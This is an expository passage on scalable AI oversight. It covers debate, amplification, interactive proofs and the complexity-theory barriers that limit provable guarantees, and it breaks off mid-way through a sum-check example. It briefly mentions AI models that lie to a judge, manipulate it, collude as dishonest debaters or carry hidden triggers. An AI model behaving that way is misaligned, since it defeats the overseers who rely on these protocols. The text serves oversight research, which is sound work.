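# Which guarantees about AI oversight are blocked by known proof barriers

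## Oversight protocols and the guarantees people want from them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. A person rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the situation to a layperson hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look. The physicist is then paid for answers that look right and has no reason to do the harder work of getting them right.

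Long tasks cause the same trouble as difficult ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a legal contract. Misplaced commas in contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle what "right" means. Paying an expert to read the whole contract yields just one training label. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. Perhaps the hardest example is in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), where an AI agent carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices that could reasonably have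 gone differently, and it has to follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. An expert reading only the finished paper would have trouble telling whether the agent had broken that rule.

An oversight protocol is a set of rules for using a little human judgement to reach a reliable verdict on a large piece of work. The game-playing program AlphaZero offers some precedent. No human Go player can tell it what move to make, but a novice can count the score at the end, and that was enough to train the program to superhuman strength. Researchers would also like proof that oversight protocols work. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, hope that debate protocols will give provable guarantees for AI training from clearly stated assumptions, as cryptographic protocols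 do for secure computer systems. The tools for this come from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires.

### Debate, amplification and single-model proof

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the model that said the most useful true things. One model's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

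Suppose two models debate where a judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first model objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of dispute the models chose to pursue, not all the considerations for and against each place.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of amplification, an oversight protocol without an opponent. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to produce such answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model.

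In a single-model interactive proof, one model exchanges messages over several rounds with a checker that trusts nothing the model says. The checker chooses its questions partly at random, so it will probably catch a model defending a false claim. The idea is decades old in cryptography, and Chen, Kalai and Xi began adapting it to AI oversight in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

These proposals rest on different assumptions. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. A defender of debate can answer that nobody has to assume honesty at the start, because training is supposed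 to produce it by letting the honest side win. But this answer holds only if lying is in fact harder than refuting a lie. Amplification assumes instead that people can break hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers.

### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists settled most of the vocabulary in the 1980s. The verifier is the weak party that decides whether to accept a claim. It may be a human, or a program that needs less compute and that people have reason to trust. The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for the claim. Here the prover is an AI model, and debate has two provers.

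A verifier can check a claim about an ability it lacks. Ann says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola. Ben can't, and doubts her. He tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. They do this ten times. If Ann can taste the difference, she gets all ten right, but if she is guessing, her chance of doing so is one in 1,024. The test gives Ben good evidence about Ann's claim even though he still can't taste the difference himself.

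This example has both properties that theorists require of a proof system. Completeness means that true claims can be made to pass, as Ann always does when she is honest. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. Formally, let *L* be the set of inputs for which the correct answer is yes. An interactive proof for *L* is complete if, for every *x* in *L*, some honest prover makes the verifier accept with probability 1. It is sound with error δ if, for every *x* outside *L* and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ. Soundness is usually harder to prove because it must hold against every prover that might cheat, including ones nobody has thought of, while completeness requires only one prover that succeeds. Soundness is also the property that matters for safety, for the same reason.

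The definitions of completeness and soundness change when there are two provers. In the formal model of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use, one prover argues for yes and the other for no. Completeness means that when the answer is yes, an honest yes-side wins with probability at least *c* against any opponent. Soundness means that when the answer is no, an honest no-side keeps the probability of a wrong yes to at most *s* against any opponent. Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap. Soundness applies only when the debater arguing for no is honest, so it guarantees nothing about two dishonest models that cooperate.

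Soundness also comes in two strengths. Statistical soundness holds against every cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Ben's test has it, since no amount of thinking helps Ann guess a coin she cannot see. Computational soundness holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time (defined below). A combination lock is secure in a similar way, because a thief could eventually find the combination but nobody has enough time. Cryptographers call a protocol with only computational soundness an *argument* and reserve the word *proof* for one with statistical soundness. Computational soundness normally depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice.

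These guarantees are of little use without limits on time and work. A verifier that redoes all of the prover's work is perfectly complete and perfectly sound, but it saves no time. Theorems about oversight therefore also include bounds on the verifier's running time, the number of questions it asks a person, and the amount of work the honest prover has to do.

### Four classes of problem

Anyone stating a guarantee has to specify which problems it covers. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how fast the required resources grow with *n*, the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and exponential if it looks like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time the question gets one symbol longer. In practice, computers can often handle polynomial growth but almost never exponential growth.

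P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Checking whether a shop's receipts add up to the declared total is in P, because checking twice as many receipts takes about twice as long.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose wedding guests have to sit at three large tables, with no two people who have quarrelled at the same one. Finding a seating plan may take a very long time, but checking one is quick. Irving and colleagues use P and NP as analogies for two levels of supervision, with P standing for tasks a person can carry out and NP for tasks a person can only judge. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but most can see whether it landed one.

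PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. A computer can try one line of play, erase it and try the next in the same memory, so the search needs little memory even though it might take an extremely long time. Irving and colleagues also mention counting the primes below a very large number, where the computer only has to store the number it has reached and the count so far.

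NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the exponential version of NP. Every yes answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, can a dozen kinds of patterned tile, whose edges have to match, cover a square floor whose width in tiles is a thirty-digit number? The question takes only a few lines to write down, but a plan that proves the answer is yes would include more tiles than there are grains of sand on Earth, and checking it would mean looking at all of them.

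Each class contains the ones before it, so a protocol that lets a polynomial-time verifier check everything in PSPACE gives a stronger guarantee than one that covers only NP. The classes describe which problems the supervision could cover if the model were strong enough, though nobody expects a trained model to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Human judgement as an oracle

An oracle is a black box that answers yes-or-no questions and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Formally, it is a function from strings of bits to a single bit, and any party with access to it gets an answer in one step.

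Researchers then describe a task as a program that sometimes queries the oracle. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a meta-analysis on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis on what remains. The statistics are ordinary computation, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires human judgement, so the program queries the oracle at that step. The oracle can also stand for other outside sources, such as a web search or a camera.

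Modelling human judgement as an oracle is practical because it requires only that we can ask a person questions. The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier has a complete mathematical description of the computation in question, for example as a circuit, a diagram of elementary logical operations. Human judgement is presumably a computation of some kind, but nobody has such a description of a lawyer or a social scientist. A theorem that holds for every possible oracle covers whichever person answers, and according to Li and colleagues, all the theoretical work on debate before theirs modelled the judge this way.

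The model also measures a protocol's human effort by the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle, because a real person has to answer each one. When a prover consults the oracle, this represents an AI model predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time.

Some oversight problems don't need an oracle. If the verifier is a trusted program and the task never calls for human judgement, the whole computation can be inspected, which changes what a counterexample means. A guarantee for a black-box judge is meant to hold for any judge, so a single oracle for which it fails refutes it. For ordinary computation, the same oracle rules out only some ways of proving the guarantee. This barrier is called relativization, and natural proofs and algebrization are two others.

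The model's most obvious omission is human error, since in the simplest version the oracle's answer is correct by definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, has to list "good human input" as a separate assumption. Random mistakes are less worrying than shared ones, because taking the majority answer from several people removes many random mistakes but not the ones most of them make. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research itself involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

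One repair is to assume that people err on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explores this assumption and points out that the fraction depends on which questions one counts. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people seldom meet, and people could get most of those wrong even if they rarely err on everyday questions.

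An oracle also receives an exact string of symbols and gives the same answer whatever came before, so neither ambiguous wording nor manipulation can affect it. Human judges read sentences, get tired, and can be persuaded to change their minds. Barnes and colleagues staged debates between humans over short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and, when pressed, claimed to have meant whatever suited them at that moment. Irving and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that a strong model could manipulate the judge through the text of the debate.

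The basic model assumes that a person could judge every step of a task. Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that a trained AI may reach an answer through a short series of steps that no person can assess, while a version with steps people can judge would be too long for anyone, including the AI, to write out. They extend the model with a second oracle for the AI's own intuitions and allow both oracles to answer "I don't know".

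The black-box assumption is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the judge as an arbitrary function, with no pattern linking its answers, but real judgement surely has some pattern that a protocol could use. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to relax the assumption to make further progress on debate.

### What researchers want to prove

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, asks for impossibility results alongside guarantees, on the sensible view that it is worth knowing early which promises nobody can keep. The guarantees that people hope for are these:

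1. One untrusted model can prove any human-judged result to a weak verifier.
2. Two competing models can between them let a weak verifier reach the right verdict on any human-judged result.
3. The honest model in such a contest needs no more computing power than solving the problem takes, however much its opponent spends.
4. A person using the protocol reaches better verdicts than the same person judging the work directly.
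5. The human effort needed has a known minimum, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure by how many bits of a debate the judge must read.
6. A given neural network will not, or cannot, do some specified thing, even on a hidden trigger input that no test has tried.
7. Soundness holds without unproved assumptions, including the cryptographic ones on which computational soundness usually depends.

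## The three proof barriers and how to tell whether a theorem is blocked

Some of the guarantees on this list run into a proof barrier, which is a theorem showing that no proof with a certain widely shared feature can settle a given question. The three known barriers came out of work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) recounts how researchers twice found a property common to almost everything they had tried and proved that no technique with that property could work. The paper then adds the third barrier.

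The questions here are about inclusions and separations. An inclusion, C ⊆ D, means that every problem in class C is also in class D. People usually prove one by giving a method for solving C's problems with D's resources. A separation, C ⊄ D, means that some problem in C is not in D. Barriers matter most for proofs of separations, which must rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has invented.

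### Relativization

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Many proofs have this property without their authors intending it. One example is the standard proof that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The proof lists all programs, repeating each one infinitely often, and defines a program D. Given a number *i* of length *n*, D runs the *i*-th program on input *i* for 2ⁿ steps and outputs the opposite of its answer. Any polynomial-time program will finish within this limit on one of its later appearances in the list, and D disagrees with it there. So D solves, in exponential time, a problem that no polynomial-time program solves.

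This technique, called diagonalization, uses the programs on the list only by running them. If they can query an oracle, D passes their queries to the same oracle, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that no relativizing argument can settle P versus NP. They found one oracle for which P = NP and another for which P ≠ NP. A relativizing proof of either answer would have to work for both oracles, including the one for which that answer is false.

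The oracle A that makes them equal answers questions about a PSPACE-complete problem, which is a problem in PSPACE that every other PSPACE problem quickly translates into. One example is deciding who wins a suitably general board game with a limited number of turns. P^A denotes the class P when programs may query A, and likewise for other classes. A polynomial-time program with this oracle can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it and asking once.

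NP^A is contained in PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can try every candidate for a short proof in turn, and it can answer any query to A itself because A is in PSPACE. Since P^A already contains all of PSPACE, P^A and NP^A are equal.

The other oracle, B, is a haystack that may hold a needle. For each length *n*, the question is whether B answers yes to any string of *n* bits. This question is in NP^B because a yes answer has a short proof, namely the needle, which a verifier can check with one query. Baker, Gill and Solovay's idea is to build B in stages so that each polynomial-time program gets the needle question wrong for at least one length. The stage for the *i*-th program goes like this:

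1. Choose *n* longer than any string that came up in earlier stages, and large enough that the program runs for fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
2. Run the program on the needle question for length *n*. Repeat earlier answers where it asks about old strings, and answer no to everything new.
3. If the program concludes that there is a needle, let B answer no to every string of length *n*. The program is wrong.
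4. If the program concludes that there is no needle, pick a string of length *n* that it never asked about and let B answer yes to it. The program is wrong again, and its run would go exactly as before, because it never looked at that string.

There is always an unexamined string left for step 4. For example, if *n* is 100 and the program takes *n*³ steps, it makes at most a million queries, but there are about 10³⁰ strings. Once every program has had its stage, none of them answers the needle question correctly for every length, so P^B ≠ NP^B.

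Aaronson and Wigderson describe a general method, which is to prove that answering some question about the oracle takes many queries, then use diagonalization to construct an oracle on which every program fails. The hard query problem depends on the theorem one wants to block. Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, discuss one that Vyas and Williams introduced in 2023 for circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that circuits below some size cannot compute a given function. The task is to find a string that isn't on a long list. If the list describes what every small circuit computes, a missing string describes a function that no small circuit computes. If finding a missing string takes too many queries, there is an oracle for which the lower bound fails.

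### Natural proofs

After 1975, many researchers turned from programs to circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes one circuit for each input length. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose size grows only polynomially with input length. Every polynomial-time program can be converted into such circuits, so a proof that some NP problem lies outside P/poly would also prove P ≠ NP. Proofs about circuits can examine individual gates, so the relativization barrier need not apply to them.

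The approach had successes in the 1980s against restricted circuits. For example, small circuits with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The proof shows that for any such circuit, one can fix most of the inputs so that the output no longer depends on the rest. Parity would still depend on the remaining inputs, because flipping any one of them flips the output.

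The argument uses the property that a function never becomes constant when all but a certain number of its inputs are fixed. Razborov and Rudich (1999) found in *Natural Proofs* that essentially all the circuit lower bounds then known relied on properties of one general type, except for lower bounds on circuits without NOT gates. Their definition of this type represents a function on *n* bits by its truth table, the list of its 2ⁿ outputs.

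A property is *constructive* if a program can tell from a function's truth table whether the function has it, in time polynomial in the table's length, 2ⁿ. It is *large* if a random function has it with probability at least 2^(−cn) for some constant *c*. It is *useful* against P/poly if, for every *k*, functions that have it need circuits larger than *n*^*k* once *n* is large enough. A lower bound proof is *natural* if it uses a useful property that is constructive and large, or that contains a narrower property that is both. The parity property is constructive and large, but useful only against circuits with few layers. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a property that is useful against all polynomial-size circuits.

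Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property would break cryptography. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a secret random seed of *k* bits into 2*k* bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Cryptographers can turn G into a pseudorandom function *f*, using G₀ and G₁ to denote the left and right halves of G's output. To evaluate *f* on an *n*-bit input, they start with the seed, apply G₀ for each 0 and G₁ for each 1 in order, and output the first bit of the final string. The possible evaluations form a binary tree of depth *n*, and each of its 2ⁿ leaves gives one entry of the truth table. Here *n* is a small power of the seed length, *k*^ε.

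Now suppose that somebody has a natural property useful against P/poly.

1. Evaluating *f* takes only *n* applications of G, so *f* has small circuits for every seed. Since the property is useful, *f* never has it once *k* is large enough.
2. Since the property is large, a truly random function has it with probability at least 2^(−cn).
3. Since the property is constructive, anyone given a truth table can check for it in time 2^(O(n)), meaning 2 to the power of some constant times *n*. This gives a test that always answers no for *f* and sometimes answers yes for a random function.
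4. Go through the forks of the tree one at a time, replacing the strings that G produces there with truly random ones. After 2ⁿ − 1 replacements, *f* has become a random function. The test's answers changed by at least 2^(−cn) overall, so some single replacement accounts for at least a 2ⁿ-th part of that. The only difference at that replacement is whether two strings came from G or from pure chance. The test can therefore tell G's output from random bits.

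The attack takes about 2^(O(k^ε)) time, where ε can be arbitrarily small. Cryptographers believe that some generators resist every attack that takes less than 2^(k^δ) time, for some fixed δ above zero. If they are right, no natural proof can show that any function lies outside P/poly. Razborov and Rudich call natural proofs "almost self-defeating", since a natural proof that hard problems exist would also yield a fast algorithm for one of them.

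Unlike the other two barriers, this one depends on an unproved assumption, that a sufficiently strong generator exists. AI systems are finding many new algorithms this year, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects some of them to break cryptosystems now in use. Breaking a particular cryptosystem wouldn't remove the barrier, though, because the barrier needs only one such generator.

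Razborov and Rudich argue that a proof cannot easily avoid the largeness condition. Suppose a proof assigns each function a complexity score, and the AND or OR of two functions never scores more than the sum of their scores. Let *f* be a function that scores *t*. Choose a function *g* at random, and let *h* output 1 exactly where *f* and *g* agree. Then *f* equals (*g* AND *h*) OR (NOT *g* AND NOT *h*), and each of the four pieces *g*, *h*, NOT *g* and NOT *h* is individually a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions scored below *t*/4, some choice of *g* would make all four pieces score below *t*/4, and *f* would score less than *t*. So whenever one function scores *t*, at least a quarter of all functions score *t*/4 or more.

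Constructivity is no easier to avoid, at least for some lower bounds. Any proof that NEXP problems lack small circuits implies that a constructive and useful property exists, so avoiding the barrier requires a property that few functions share. Diagonalization can provide one. Aaronson and Wigderson explain that a diagonal argument singles out a function by its ability to simulate a whole class of machines, which a random function lacks. Razborov and Rudich say explicitly that their result has no bearing on what diagonalization may achieve.

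### Algebrization

In the early 1990s, researchers found a way past relativization called arithmetization, which converts a logical formula into a polynomial. NOT *x* becomes 1 − *x*, and *x* AND *y* becomes *xy*. The formula "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true" becomes *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the polynomial gives the formula's truth value, but it also has values at other points. In arithmetic modulo 7, it equals 6 when *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Such a polynomial is a low-degree extension of the original yes-or-no function.

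The additional points help a verifier because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of the points in a large field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as arithmetic modulo a prime). If a prover misdescribes a polynomial, checking one random point will probably expose the error. Arithmetization led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, even though the theorem fails for some oracles. By this theorem, a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE claim by questioning a single untrusted prover.

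Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf then combined arithmetization, which doesn't relativize, with diagonalization, which isn't natural. This gave them a circuit lower bound that evaded both barriers, though for a very large class of problems. Aaronson and Wigderson showed that the same two tools can't prove P ≠ NP.

Their definition gives one side an oracle A and the other side a low-degree extension of it, which they write Ã. More exactly, for each input length *m* and each finite field, Ã supplies a polynomial that agrees with A on all strings of *m* bits and whose degree in each variable stays below a fixed constant. The definition treats inclusions and separations differently:

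- An inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã.
- A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã.

If a single choice of A and Ã violates the condition, the statement needs non-algebrizing methods.

The extension goes to the class that makes the statement easier to satisfy. That is D in an inclusion, because D has to solve C's problems, and C in a separation, because C has to contain a problem D can't solve. One reason to extend only one side is that every theorem that relativizes then also algebrizes, since a class with Ã can do at least as much as the same class with A. The new barrier therefore covers everything the old one did. Another reason is that Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove that IP = PSPACE algebrizes with the extension on both sides.

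With their definition the proof is short. In the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, the prover does almost all the computation. The verifier uses its own description of the problem only at the end, when it computes the value of a polynomial at a random point. If the problem involves queries to A, this step requires values at points that aren't strings of bits, where A is undefined. The verifier queries Ã instead, and the rest of the protocol is unchanged.

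The table lists the main cases that Aaronson and Wigderson worked out.

| Statement | Meaning | Does it algebrize? |
|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | One untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim | Yes |
| MIP = NEXP | Several provers who cannot communicate with each other can do the same for NEXP | Yes |
| MA_EXP ⊄ P/poly | Some problems with exponentially long proofs and a randomised verifier lack polynomial-size circuits | Yes |
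| P = NP | Whatever is quick to check is quick to solve | No |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve | No |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Polynomial memory solves some problems that polynomial time cannot | No |
| NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Some NEXP problems lack polynomial-size circuits | No |

The PSPACE-complete oracle from 1975 works again for P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE, together with an extension that is also computable in polynomial memory.

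Ruling out an algebrizing proof of P = NP takes more work, because a program looking for the needle can now also query the polynomial at points between the strings. If the extension has degree one in every variable, then in most fields a single query at the point whose coordinates are all ½ is enough to calculate the sum of A's answers over every string. Aaronson and Wigderson therefore allow degree two. They show that after a limited number of queries, some polynomial still equals zero at every point the program examined but has a needle elsewhere, so the program can't tell whether a needle exists.

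One oracle that makes NEXP ⊄ P/poly false contains the answers of every exponential-time program, at addresses scrambled by one secret string. A small circuit with that string built in can look up any answer it needs, so NEXP has small circuits relative to this oracle.

The algebrization barrier has a gap, however, because two algebrizing theorems can together imply a statement that doesn't algebrize, as Chen, Hu and Ren point out. For example, if algebrizing proofs showed that some class C satisfies both C ⊆ NEXP and C ⊄ P/poly, they would together give NEXP ⊄ P/poly, even though no single algebrizing argument can. A newer notion, affine relativization, closes the gap by giving both sides the same degree-one extension. Still, every superpolynomial lower bound for unrestricted circuits that Chen, Hu and Ren knew of algebrizes.

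### What a barrier leaves open

A barrier shows that a particular kind of technique can't prove a statement, which doesn't make the statement false or unprovable. Relativization blocks proofs of both P = NP and P ≠ NP, and one of them must be true. To show that a statement is unprovable, somebody would have to show that it doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics, as Razborov and Rudich note, and nobody has done this for P versus NP. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, observes that barrier results have the form "technique X will not suffice to prove Y", but people would like to know whether all known techniques fail. He asks whether ten years of failed attempts by AI would establish that, and concludes that they probably wouldn't, because AI will not have made every connection between the parts of mathematics by then.

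A recent theorem shows how a proof can get past a barrier and still leave the main question open. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products, and the only difference is that the permanent has no minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, at least with algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of polynomials with small algebraic circuits and VNP is a class that contains all of VP and also the permanent.

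On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the conjecture, and its competitor OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic proved that the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix needs an algebraic circuit of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least some constant times". OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound is enough because both outgrow every polynomial. A polynomial *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and for any *k*, both (log *n*)^(4/3) and (log *n*)^(5/4) eventually overtake *k* log *n*. Both bounds are far below 2ⁿ, roughly the size of the best known circuits. They hold in every field except those where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same in those fields and the permanent equals the determinant.

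Aaronson says that both proofs end with a diagonalization, which he thinks should let them evade the natural proofs barrier. This fits the point about largeness, since a diagonal argument doesn't rely on a property that random functions share. He thinks there is probably an explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but he doesn't yet know what it is. Researchers also hadn't settled how far the natural proofs barrier carries over to algebraic circuits, so evading it here is less of an achievement than it would be for P ≠ NP.

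The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why the method doesn't extend to ordinary circuits. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. For instance, they can't read the individual digits of a number, as ordinary circuits can. Fortnow points out that random sampling makes it easy to decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, while the similar-looking problem of deciding whether an ordinary circuit ever outputs "true" is as hard as any problem in NP, even for circuits with just two layers. The new theorem doesn't even imply the closest equivalent of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits, which concerns circuits with a limited number of layers and is weaker than the claim that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits.

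### Which separations are still open

P versus NP remained open in early December 2026. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is proved, and advises against expecting AI to settle it soon. Aaronson disagrees about the timing. He wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that P ≠ NP is true from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long NP problems take. By 24 November he had raised it to 96% because of VP ≠ VNP.

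*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI companies are withholding results. But the specific claim it traces to Aaronson is about cryptography, and nobody has published a resolution of P versus NP.

P versus PSPACE is open too. A proof of P ≠ NP would settle it, because NP lies inside PSPACE, but P ≠ PSPACE could be true even if P = NP. NEXP versus P/poly is also open. Nobody can rule out that small circuits solve every problem in NEXP, including enormous tiling puzzles. Chen, Hu and Ren described the question as open in November 2025, and Fortnow concluded a year later that VP ≠ VNP provides no technique strong enough to separate traditional complexity classes.

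Fortnow may be right that P versus NP will take a long time, but recent experience gives little reason to be confident of that. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of that sort to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

### Testing a guarantee

The first step in telling whether a barrier blocks an oversight guarantee is to check which judges the guarantee covers. If it is meant to hold for every oracle, and so for any human judge, a single counterexample refutes it. For example, someone might promise a program that can question any judge and determine, in polynomial time, whether there is some *n*-bit document the judge would reject. This promise fails for the haystack oracle B. No proof can establish it, so its author has to weaken it, perhaps by assuming something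 about how the judge's answers relate to one another.

No oracle can refute a guarantee about ordinary computation, so the way to tell whether one is blocked is to work out what else it would imply. For example, an unconditional proof that a polynomial-time verifier can learn something from a debate that it could not have computed alone would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Debates with such a verifier settle only questions in PSPACE, so if P = PSPACE, the verifier could have computed the answers alone. The proof would therefore have to get past the barriers to separating P from PSPACE. It could not relativize, provided the step from the guarantee to the separation also relativizes. The corresponding inference for algebrization is less secure, because of the gap that Chen, Hu and Ren identified. The natural proofs barrier is relevant only if the guarantee implies a circuit lower bound, such as a claim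 that no network below a certain size can perform some task. A proof of P ≠ PSPACE would not by itself prove the guarantee.

Barriers usually don't apply to a guarantee that consists of a construction, meaning a protocol and a proof that it works. They usually don't apply to conditional results either, because these assume the part that nobody can prove, such as the claim that no fast program can break a certain code. For example, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson proved that if NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, then it shrinks to a much smaller class whose problems have short proofs that a randomised verifier can check. Aaronson and Wigderson found that this theorem algebrizes, although algebrizing methods can't settle whether NEXP has such circuits. Some constructions are exceptions. IP = PSPACE rests on an explicit protocol, but proving it still required a technique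 that doesn't relativize.

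## One untrusted model proving any human-judged result

The simplest kind of oversight would need only one AI model. The model carries out a long task that depends on many human judgements and reports the result. The verifier then questions the model until it is convinced or catches a lie, asking a real person only a few questions. Formally, the hoped-for theorem is that for every oracle and every computation that queries it *t* times, there is an interactive proof in which the verifier makes far fewer than *t* oracle queries, accepts true results with probability at least 2/3, and accepts false ones with probability at most 1/3, whatever the model does.

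IP = PSPACE already provides something very close to this for ordinary computation. It is natural to hope that the same protocol would work when some steps are human judgements.

### How the sum-check protocol works

Suppose a company's contracts have three optional parts: a penalty clause, an arbitration clause, and a named city for arbitration. Every contract must have a penalty clause or an arbitration clause, and any contract with an arbitration clause must name a city. Four of the eight possible contracts follow these rules, which anyone can check by listing them. But with 100 optional parts, there are about 10³⁰ possible contracts, and there is no known fast way to count the compliant ones in general.

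Let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the three parts, with 1 for included and 0 for left out. Arithmetization turns "*x* or *y*" into *x* + *y* − *xy*, and "if *y* then *z*" into 1 − *y* + *yz*. Their product, P(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *y* + *yz*), equals 1 for a contract that complies and 0 for one that doesn't. The model's claim is that the eight values of P add up to 4. The verifier checks this in arithmetic modulo 101:

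1. It asks the model to add up P over all choices of *y* and *z*, leaving *x* open. An honest model sends 2*x* + 1. The values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 as they should.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The model is now committed to the claim that the remaining sum, with *x* fixed at 10, is 21.
3. The verifier asks for the sum with *y* left open, and the model sends 9*y*² − 28*y* + 20. The values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which add up to 21. The verifier picks *y* = 3, and the claim becomes 17.
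4. With *z* left open, the model sends 34 − 51*z*. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and −17, which add up to 17. The verifier picks *z* = 5, and the claim becomes −221, which is 82 modulo 101.
5. The verifier works out P(10, 3, 5) from the house rules, gets 82 as well, and accepts.

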